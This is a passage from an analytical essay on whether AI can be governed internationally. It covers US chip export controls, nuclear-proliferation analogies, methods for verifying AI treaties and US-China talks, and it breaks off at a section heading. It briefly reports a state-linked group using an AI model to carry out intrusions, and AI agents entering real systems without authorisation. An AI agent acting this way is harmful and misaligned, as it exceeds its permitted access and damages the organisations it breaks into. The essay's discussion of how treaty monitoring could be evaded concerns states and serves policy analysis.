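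The limit of twelve million units is about the computing power of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion to China. American companies operating there do not need these licences if they meet reporting conditions, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

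The rule's legal basis is less secure than its reach suggests. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its export regulations because the customer received no goods or software. It had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which implies it doubted its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises both points and points to signs of a split within the government, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for BIS to issue. Courts or a later president could undo the rule, as Trump's administration undid Biden's framework.

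### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Most public evidence of smuggling consists of allegations, two of which Singh reports. The American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. But DePue made his claim in a social media post, and the companies could have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

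Even when officials approve a chip sale, they may know little about who will end up using the chips. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation which found that one approved H200 buyer, New Matrix, had an address in an empty building near Beijing and owners with ties to an investment firm on an American restricted list. None of this evidence gives a reliable count of how many chips evade the controls.

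China's own production is just as hard to assess. James judged in August that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market, but Beijing had helped by keeping out the H200, so their market share is poor evidence of quality. Chinese companies still want to rent American chips, which suggests that domestic ones are too few or too slow for some of their work. The restrictions on chip-making tools may stay effective longer than those on chips, because smuggling chips is easier than copying one of ASML's machines.

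### What the controls delay

No one can observe how far behind China would be if it had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022, but a rough calculation gives some idea of how much delay the new rule could add. Suppose the rule took away all of China's rented capacity, which the Institute for Progress estimates at a quarter of the total. China would need a little over three months of progress to make up for the loss if methods improve threefold a year, or about two months if they improve sixfold. If the rented share were a third, the delay would be about four and a half months at the threefold rate, or just under three at the sixfold rate.

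The delay could be longer if the companies training China's best models rent more than the average, which seems likely, or if a chip shortage also slows their research into better methods. It could be shorter if they evade the rule or China produces more chips. Even so, an extra two to four months would add substantially to a lead of four to eight months. AISI argues that defenders can use that time to repair their systems before the same attacking ability becomes available without safeguards. On this evidence, the controls delay China by months rather than years, and Washington would have to keep tightening them to preserve even that delay.

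### A cartel aimed at its main rival

American chip controls resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group, except that they target America's main rival instead of including it. Gheorghe's theory implies that such a cartel will struggle, because China has a strong reason to become a competing supplier of chips. China is already a competing supplier of AI models, and its companies undercut American companies by giving away the weights of their best open models.

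The countries in between have also had less say than members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which adopts its guidelines by consensus. The US government alone decided that Singapore and Brazil were risky. Some of these countries may still cooperate, partly because they need the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such reporting would help any future agreement.

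The controls have already damaged relations with Beijing. China's commerce ministry said that the November rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion". Trump and Xi still met that week, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that chip controls remained unresolved. China can retaliate because American manufacturers need its rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts.

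That mutual dependence has produced at least one bargain. In November 2025 the United States agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its trade restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklists. In exchange, China suspended its new rare-earth controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The deal shows that both governments will trade export controls for something they want, though it had nothing to do with AI safety. Beijing turned away most of the H200s but protested at losing rented access to other American chips, so Washington may still have something to offer. In return for limiting the publication of dangerous models, China could demand chips much better than the H200, which would shorten the lead the controls are meant to protect.

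## Whether many states and groups with advanced AI would be unstable

The United States and the Soviet Union kept the bomb from other countries partly because each expected to be in more danger if many countries had it. If the leading states expect the same of advanced AI, they have a reason to bargain before it spreads further. Nuclear strategists judge such dangers by two kinds of stability. Crisis stability exists when no side gains by striking first, and arms-race stability exists when no side gains by building more weapons.

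In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explained how fear alone could make a crisis unstable. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, each may attack because it expects the other to. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* says this idea arguably underlay the ABM Treaty and SALT I. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) argues that the same fear also drives arms races, only more slowly. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had studied a first strike the previous summer. Acton claims only that such fears make a bad crisis more likely to end in war, not that they cause most wars.

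### Waltz and Sagan on more nuclear states

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread of the bomb would be better than either no spread or a rapid one. Leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge the enemy's strength and expect to survive a defeat. Against a nuclear state, knowing that a few warheads might get through is enough to deter them. In 1962 the American air force promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not promise to destroy them all. Waltz thought this kind of doubt would protect even small arsenals, since a state could hide ten real warheads among ten dummies. He also expected new nuclear states to be careful, because rulers want their country to survive so that they can keep ruling it.

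A deterrent force had to meet three requirements, in his view:

- Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
- Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
- Nobody should be able to set it off by accident or without authority.

Scott Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, doubted that the organisations in charge of the weapons would meet these requirements. A government may want a safe arsenal, but armed forces follow routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, but its dawn patrols landed at the same time every morning. Israel attacked just after they landed and destroyed almost all of Egypt's force within hours. China first tested a bomb in 1964 but had no missiles that could reliably survive an attack until the early 1980s.

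Sagan also documented safety failures during the Cuban missile crisis. A radar operator loaded a test tape, and officers briefly believed that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. Officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles to allow a launch without permission, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. Sagan reasoned that if a professional military under firm civilian control had such failures, new nuclear states would probably have more.

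No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which supports Waltz, but Sagan's cases suggest that luck played a part. There is also evidence that instability can make states more careful. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) used data on pairs of nuclear-armed states and found that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the chance of conventional war, presumably because governments avoid small fights that could turn nuclear. Such an incentive would then make wars rarer but more dangerous.

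Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls Waltz's debate with Sagan over the spread of nuclear weapons an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. Waltz's disadvantage grows with the number of chances for something to go wrong.

### The arithmetic of pairs

Among *n* holders of a weapon, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could fight each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 1 per cent chance of a serious conflict in any year. The chance of at least one such conflict among *p* pairs in a year is then 1 − 0.99ᵖ.

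| Holders | Pairs | Yearly chance of at least one serious conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | about 10% |
| 9 | 36 | about 30% |
| 20 | 190 | about 85% |

For twenty holders to be as safe as five, each pair would have to be about nineteen times less likely to fight. Waltz could answer that the weapons make their holders more cautious, but a nineteenfold reduction is a lot to expect from that caution.

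The calculation is crude because it treats all pairs as equally hostile and independent of one another. India and Pakistan are far more likely to fight each other than Britain and France are. If only one in ten of the 190 pairs were hostile, the yearly chance would fall from 85 to about 17 per cent.

Conflicts also spread from one pair to another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that opposing great powers now back India and Pakistan for the first time, and that six outside states are involved in Sudan's war. If conflicts tend to occur in the same years, there would be more quiet years than the table implies, but the bad years would be worse.

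Accidents of the kind Sagan describes can happen with a single holder, so their expected number rises with the number of holders rather than the number of pairs. If each of twenty holders had a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent. Counting holders suits AI better than counting pairs, because the holders could include companies, criminals and terrorists. If a thousand groups had a dangerous model and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with it in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent.

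### Why Waltz's argument fits AI badly

Waltz welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons only if it was slow enough to give states time to learn to live with them. Open-weight models can spread AI abilities much faster.

He also thought nuclear arsenals could stop growing, because new missiles do not make a rival's old ones useless. By contrast, when Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete. AI is more like the battleship in this respect. Software that looks for flaws to exploit competes with software that repairs them, and attacking drones have to get past defending ones. A state can have enough warheads to deter any attacker, but it may never have good enough AI while its rivals keep improving theirs. Hatz found that scholars tend not to call the whole AI competition an arms race, because AI has so many non-military uses, but they agree that it could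 include an arms race in military applications.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a lead in AI might also be self-reinforcing. If so, rivals would have the same reason to act early as they do under deterrence by sabotage.

Governments would have to judge all this without knowing how good their rivals' AI was. According to the Modern War Institute's essay on the nuclear comparison, this uncertainty could encourage arms races and aggressive spying, or it could make a first strike less tempting because nobody could be confident it would work. AI could help an attacker find the submarines and mobile missiles that other states rely on for retaliation. It could also help the defender produce better decoys, and any lead in this contest would probably be brief, according to the essay.

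The essay also covers the possibility that American allies without nuclear weapons obtain such tracking systems. South Korea already plans to destroy North Korean missiles with conventional weapons if it has to. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Better tracking in the South could therefore make the North more inclined to fire early, even if the South did not intend to attack.

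AI would also leave less time to correct mistakes. Cold War leaders usually had hours to decide how to respond to an incident, but only automated defences could react in time to thousands of drones arriving at once. If one side's system registered a fault as an attack and fired, the other side's system might fire back before an officer on either side understood what had happened.

Retaliation depends on knowing whom to punish. Waltz argued that a state that set off a bomb anonymously could not be sure of escaping blame, but it would be easier to escape blame for a cyberattack. When thousands of people have copies of the same open-weight model, identifying the model doesn't identify the attacker, so the victim might do nothing or retaliate against the wrong country. *Against racing to AGI* adds that small AI-steered drones could let armed forces, and perhaps private groups, do a great deal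 of damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line.

Some attackers would not fear retaliation even if their victims could identify them. Waltz's rulers had cities to lose, but a terrorist group may have no territory and members who expect to die. Kempkey and colleagues break the danger from such groups into three factors:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity

If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success by half, expected harm would triple, even if each successful attack did no more damage. These numbers are invented, but Kempkey and colleagues think AI help with planning is likely to increase both factors. They are less sure about severity, because attackers would still have to obtain materials and carry out the attack. They estimate only the direction of the change, not its size, and their estimates apply only if attackers can get capable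 models.

### Evidence from drones, hackers and AI agents

Drones show how quickly a cheap weapon can spread. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023 alone, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Some cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly attack drones, although attacks were already rising before those reports. The cartels have so far gained human skill rather than AI, so their drones are better evidence of how cheap weapons spread than of what AI adds.

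AI matters more in Ukraine, which relies on it heavily to identify targets. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) estimates that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and writes that they have stopped a much larger country's army from advancing. In the long run, however, he expects victory to go to states that can run enormous drone forces from large data centres, above all China and the United States, rather than to small countries. Ferguson invests in many AI companies, which may bias his forecast, but large states do have more factories and chips. If he is right, the spread of drones will make many groups more dangerous, but not as strong as the great powers.

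Cyberattacks that use AI are harder to count because victims may not know that AI was involved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company said the model had done most of the work. If Anthropic was right about who was responsible, the case shows a leading state using AI for espionage rather than a newcomer catching up. But Anthropic discovered the operation because it could see how customers were using its model, and no company can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

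The broadcaster VOA reported that in 2026 AI agents also entered real systems without authorisation, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Australian government health portal. These agents ran on models from OpenAI, one of the most experienced developers. Sagan's argument about nuclear accidents applies here too, since developers with less money and skill would probably have more trouble controlling their agents.

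### The case for wide distribution

Some people think AI would be safer if many states and groups had it. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended his company's open-weight models by arguing that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep malicious users in check. Wide access would also let small countries and companies find and repair flaws in their own software without a foreign supplier's permission.

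Supporters of wide distribution also fear that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else. Someone who thinks this is likely might reasonably accept a greater risk of terrorism to avoid it.

The argument about defence is strongest for software, where the tool that finds a flaw can also help to fix it. Even there, an attacker needs only one hospital that has not installed the fix. The argument is weaker for biological weapons. A model might help scientists design a vaccine in days, but factories and clinics would still need months to make and deliver it.

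The argument about domination has a different weakness, which is that having a second-rate AI model does not guarantee that a state can deter a rival with a better one. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a large one because a few surviving warheads would do terrible damage. Zuckerberg himself assumes in his argument that those with more computing power will prevail, and the same advantage could help a leading state dominate countries that have copies of its older models. Wide distribution may help weaker states defend themselves, as Ukraine has done, but not protect them from a rival that is far ahead.

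The benefits and dangers also vary by capability. There is a good case for giving everyone tools that repair software, but a much weaker one for publishing a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

### When danger leads to a bargain

Shared danger has already led the United States and China to one modest agreement. After their leaders met in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents. One expert told VOA that it might cover an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to share. The agreement would not require either country to limit its AI. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might be close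 to the most that the relationship allowed, because China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up.

Ferguson thinks instability will mostly convince leaders that larger bargains are useless. The parts of AI weapons, including drone designs, explosives, chips and open models, are already widespread and easy to hide. He doubts that the American or Chinese leader would accept limits on superintelligence while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies were pursuing it too. But he believes the United States and China could keep some order among smaller powers if they chose to cooperate, and that they may work together to prevent terrorism and accidental war.

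More AI developers make the world more dangerous, which gives the leaders in AI a stronger reason to strike a bargain. But *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if AI development spreads to more countries, an agreement will have to satisfy more governments. When the superpowers drafted the NPT, they had only a handful of determined states to restrain.

Leaders also have less reason to stop a weapon from spreading if they expect it to hurt mainly their rival. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and that AI tested in smaller wars is spreading to other armed forces. A great power may accept the instability its partners' drones cause as long as those drones tie down its opponent. *The Closing Window* warns that a long war between the great powers could end talks and increase the pressure on both sides to build more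 powerful AI.

It is probably too late to agree on distribution controls for drones. Agreement is more likely on models that could help amateurs make a pathogen, which the United States and China both have reason to fear. But governments often act on a danger only after it has caused a disaster, and by then anyone might be able to download such a model.

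## Whether compliance with AI limits could be checked

A government that agrees to limit its AI will want to know whether its rival is keeping to the same limits. Nuclear inspectors can count the fuel in a reactor without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. But an inspector in an AI data centre might see too little to detect a violation and still learn more than the host government would accept.

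### What makes a technology easy to inspect

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, yet states have limited some of these technologies and failed to limit others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes part of the difference to two features of the technology itself.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. It depends on what the two versions look like, how they are made, where they are deployed and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to catch cheating.

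Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, an inspector checking one thing may learn about many others. Someone visiting a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones would also see how the country builds its other drones, and learn which factories to bomb in a war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability reduces the chance of detecting a violation, and high integration increases what the monitor gains from inspecting.

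Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They studied 29 cases in all, because several of the technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements rely on spies and satellites, or restrict where inspectors may go. |
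| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements usually need intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, recent drones and spacecraft since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The pattern fits their theory, but there are only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments may never have had much interest in limiting. Vaynman and Volpe also graded every case themselves. They claim that technology makes some agreements much harder to design, not that it settles the outcome alone.

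### Why inspectors could enter reactors but not spacecraft

Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart because the same plants can supply both power stations and bombs. In 1963 American intelligence described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Spies could often find a plant but not learn what went on inside, so the NPT needed inspectors.

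States could tolerate these inspectors because nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other technology, partly for safety. A visitor to a reactor learns how quickly the country could make a bomb but little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign in the records that the officials feared for their wider military secrets. The officials also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

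Nuclear inspections are an encouraging precedent for AI only up to a point. West Germany had no nuclear weapons to hide, and the NPT never required the superpowers to open their own weapons plants to inspectors. Checking limits on the leading AI states would require inspecting the places those states most want to protect.

Space technology became harder to inspect as it developed. The first satellites had only a few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from possible weapons. According to a 1966 report, the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty therefore banned such bombs without providing for inspections.

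During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with others. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Armed forces were beginning to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies were selling satellite services to shippers and surveyors. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle and refused, but they could not devise a way for Moscow to check its purpose. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons.

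Two more rounds failed in the 1980s. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal enough about American satellites to "create an unacceptable risk". The last round, from 1987 to 1989, failed even though the two governments were by then working out how to inspect each other's missiles.

Some scholars blame the end of détente after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first round had stalled months before the invasion, and that the same governments signed SALT II in June 1979. Their reply works well for the first round. The 1984 report is weaker evidence, because a government that did not want a ban would probably also have blamed verification.

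### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The features that make an AI system military are in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But armed forces and companies will use similar systems for so many purposes that a government will fear that inspecting one use would expose the others. They conclude that attempts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges", even between states that see a benefit in restraint. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, although states could then respond only after the damage was done.

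They are more confident in this forecast than their data directly justify. They left out technologies that only improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as one of these technologies. Their forecast also concerns military uses of AI, but an agreement could limit military and civilian uses alike. SALT I counted missile silos, which satellites could see, and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan ruled out national enrichment plants whatever their purpose. If a treaty banned every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to determine what the model was for.

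How far this helps depends on what the rule covers:

| Object of the rule | What outsiders can see | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | The site's capacity and whatever else runs there |
| Individual chips | Almost nothing after the sale | Where the armed forces keep their computing power |
| Training runs | At most, how much power the site draws | The developer's methods, data and model |
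| Released weights | The model itself, which anyone can download and test | Nothing, since nobody needs to inspect |
| Battlefield software | How a weapon behaves in use | How the weapon works and how to defeat it |
| A rule that humans decide | Nothing reliable | How commanders give and confirm orders |

A ban on publishing weights is the easiest of these limits to check, though checking for publication would not reveal a secret transfer. A ceiling on large data centres resembles the limits on warships, because outsiders can see both from a distance but must not look too closely inside. Governments could reduce the risk of inspections exposing secrets by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which would give them some of the isolation that made reactor inspections tolerable. Large training runs are more like uranium enrichment, because their purpose is hard to see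 from outside but they take place at a limited number of sites.

Limits on battlefield software would be harder to verify than limits on training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), a large team led from the University of Oxford, separate three stages: developers train a model, someone installs it in a device, and soldiers use the device. Inspectors could check the training in a data centre. But a drone's owner can replace its software after it leaves the factory, and a rival allowed to read that software would learn how to beat it. The team judges that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments probably could after five years of serious work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

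A rule that humans must make the decision to fire is at least as hard to check. An inspector could see that an officer has to press a button before a system fires, but a software update could remove that step in wartime. Logs could show that the officer approved each strike, but not whether they had time to think about it.

Governments sometimes accept promises they cannot check. They negotiated for decades over how to verify a ban on chemical weapons before agreeing to one, yet they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections. Harack and colleagues note that one reason was that the great powers did not expect secret violations to threaten them seriously. Governments might also accept an unverified promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, because each has its own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine. A secret training run that produced a much stronger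 model would be more threatening, so governments would want firmer evidence about such runs.

### Five ways to check

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 combine several methods, because each misses something.

| Method | What it detects | What it reveals to a rival | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | Where a country keeps its computing power | Only in pieces, such as export licences and import reports |
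| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Little that spies could not find anyway | Yes, but it does not show what the chips compute |
| On-site inspection | Extra chips, altered wiring, broken seals | Whatever the inspectors see and remember | Routine for nuclear material, but not for AI |
| Evidence from hardware | Computing that differs from what the developer declared | Ideally, only whether the work passed | In part, but not securely enough for rival great powers |
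| Protected whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Whatever the informant knows | Governments could set it up quickly, but its effectiveness is uncertain |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as the developer says, that they comply with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no secret data centres exist. A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the country can hide others.

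A registry and satellite images mainly help find those other sites. The registry would have to include chips that companies have already bought, and not all owners would come forward. Scher and colleagues expect Beijing and Washington each to assume the other is hiding chips. The researchers propose that intelligence agencies and police trace old chips through sales records, power use and informants. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports would supply a small part of such a registry.

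Inspectors can count chips and check the wiring, but they would remember any sensitive information they saw. Armed forces might also refuse to reveal where their computing power is, since a rival could attack it. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could seal and monitor data centres built into shipping containers, which the owner could then move to an undisclosed place. They list this as a research topic, and nobody has yet shown that both sides could trust it.

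### Proving what a chip computed

The most ambitious proposals would let a state prove that it followed the rules without showing anyone its models. They rely on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a set of data. It does not reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can repeat the calculation and see whether the string matches. Harack and colleagues would use commitments roughly as follows:

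1. The developer declares what it will compute and on which chips.
2. As the chips work, their own security features or devices on the network cables produce commitments to the data.
3. The inspectors afterwards choose some of the work at random.
4. The developer sends the full data for that work to a neutral data centre, which both sides guard and neither can read from.
5. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, test them against the rules and report only the result.

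Inspectors may also have reasons to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

Random checks find large violations much more easily than small ones. If a share *f* of the work breaks the rules and inspectors check *k* pieces, the chance that they find at least one violation is

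1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With 300 checks, inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that broke the rules in 1 per cent of its work. If the developer broke them in only 0.1 per cent of its work, the chance would be about 26 per cent. Even these figures assume that the commitments cover all the work and that inspectors recognise every violation they examine.

Some of the equipment for checking compliance already exists. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), the Oxford report's lead author, describes in *AI Verification* a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the non-profit OpenMined in which each organisation kept its own data private. He thinks governments and companies could use the method widely now for commercial models. But these features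 were not designed to resist a great power, and he warns against relying on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The demonstration cannot show whether they would, because everyone involved wanted it to work.

China would also have to trust chips designed in the United States, or the United States would have to trust chips designed in China. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to the network. These could use older and simpler chips, which the two sides could make or test together. They estimate that engineers might build and install such devices within months, though a complete system would take a few years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They list proving that a cluster did only the work its owner declared, using the data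 passing between chips, as an unsolved problem.

Amodei fears a disaster within six to twelve months, but the equipment to verify his speed limit is years away. So an agreement made soon would have to start with cruder methods, such as inspectors, power readings and informants.

### Whistleblowers and layers of evidence

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can uncover things that no sensor would, such as an order to falsify records. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret project with thousands of chips needs builders, engineers and electricians, any of whom might talk, but a few people could run a copied model. A government that is cheating can also punish anyone who reports it. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff a useful supplement but too unreliable to support an agreement on its own.

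Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Nobody has measured how likely each layer is to expose a violation, but if each had an even chance, at least one of the six would expose it about 98 per cent of the time. A secret data centre, however, would contain no inspectors' sensors or network devices. If only the three layers that rely on people could find it, the chance would fall to about 88 per cent on the same assumption, and lower if one small and loyal team could evade all three.

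### What would still escape

Baker and colleagues deliberately cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A lower threshold would mean inspecting small businesses and perhaps home computers, and small violations could be too small to distinguish from sensor error. A cheat could therefore try to avoid detection by dividing its training among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency, so they would extend monitoring to small data centres.

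One proposed safeguard against hidden clusters is to account for the world's advanced chips, since the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for cheating. This is sensible, but the count would have to be almost complete. If the world had 10 million chips as powerful as the H100 and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would still be missing. About 780 H100s running at half their peak speed could reach the upper training limit in MIRI's draft within 30 days, so a cheat would need less than a hundredth of the missing chips. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

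More efficient training makes the problem worse, and the improvements may not arrive steadily. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft would ban research into more efficient training and allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had broken the ban. This rule could catch a developer that used a new method at a monitored site, but not a researcher who kept one on a laptop.

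Baker and colleagues define large-scale work by what leading developers use at the time, rather than by a fixed limit. This keeps monitoring manageable as computing grows, but inspectors would stop watching older levels of capability as those levels become cheaper to reach. Like chip controls, such monitoring would do little in the long run to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading.

Models that already exist are the hardest to control. Using one can take little computing power, and even brief use might help someone make a weapon. A request may be lawful when a security researcher makes it but criminal when a thief does, so inspectors would need to know both who was asking and what the model answered. To find out, they would have to read private conversations and government secrets.

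Harack and colleagues propose that monitored chips run only models on an approved list, and that inspectors check a random sample of the models' work, after a delay if needed to protect military secrets. Baker and colleagues add that developers might encrypt a model so that only monitored chips could run it. Neither measure would help once a model's weights were public. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, since controlling its use afterwards would require much more intrusive monitoring. A treaty to do this would require verification equipment to be in place before developers reached the dangerous capability, and most of that equipment has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

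## Whether the leading states would accept limits on themselves

Good monitoring helps only governments that want an agreement. The best evidence of what the United States and China might accept is what they have already said to each other about AI. Since 2023 they have agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, but neither has promised to give up any models, chips or weapons.

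### From Woodside to Lima

When President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the two capitals, and the leaders authorised further talks.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for restrictions as a trap.

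American officials disagree about why Beijing was so unenthusiastic. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders care less than Americans do about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and more about using AI in factories and services. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and went to Geneva, doubts this. He points out that the heads of China's top AI laboratories complain that they have too little computing power to keep up.

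The disagreement matters for any bargain. If Beijing doesn't want AGI, it would lose little from a ban on the largest training runs and would object mainly to the chip controls. If it wants AGI but lacks the chips, the same ban would look like a way to keep China behind for good. The laboratories' complaints are evidence for Remler's view, though companies may be more ambitious than their government.

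Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* offers another explanation for the failure of the Geneva talks: diplomats and White House staff ran them, rather than institutions that could test advanced models or had authority over them. The channel did not outlast Biden's presidency.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi reached one understanding, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording covers only the decision itself. A president could still make that decision personally after an AI system had raised the alarm and drafted the options. The understanding therefore does not cover the kind of false alarm that worried people during the Cold War.

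The understanding also required little of either government, since neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Still, Beijing had suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington only four months earlier, over American arms sales to Taiwan, and Sullivan called the understanding "a breaking of the seal".

### The change after Mythos

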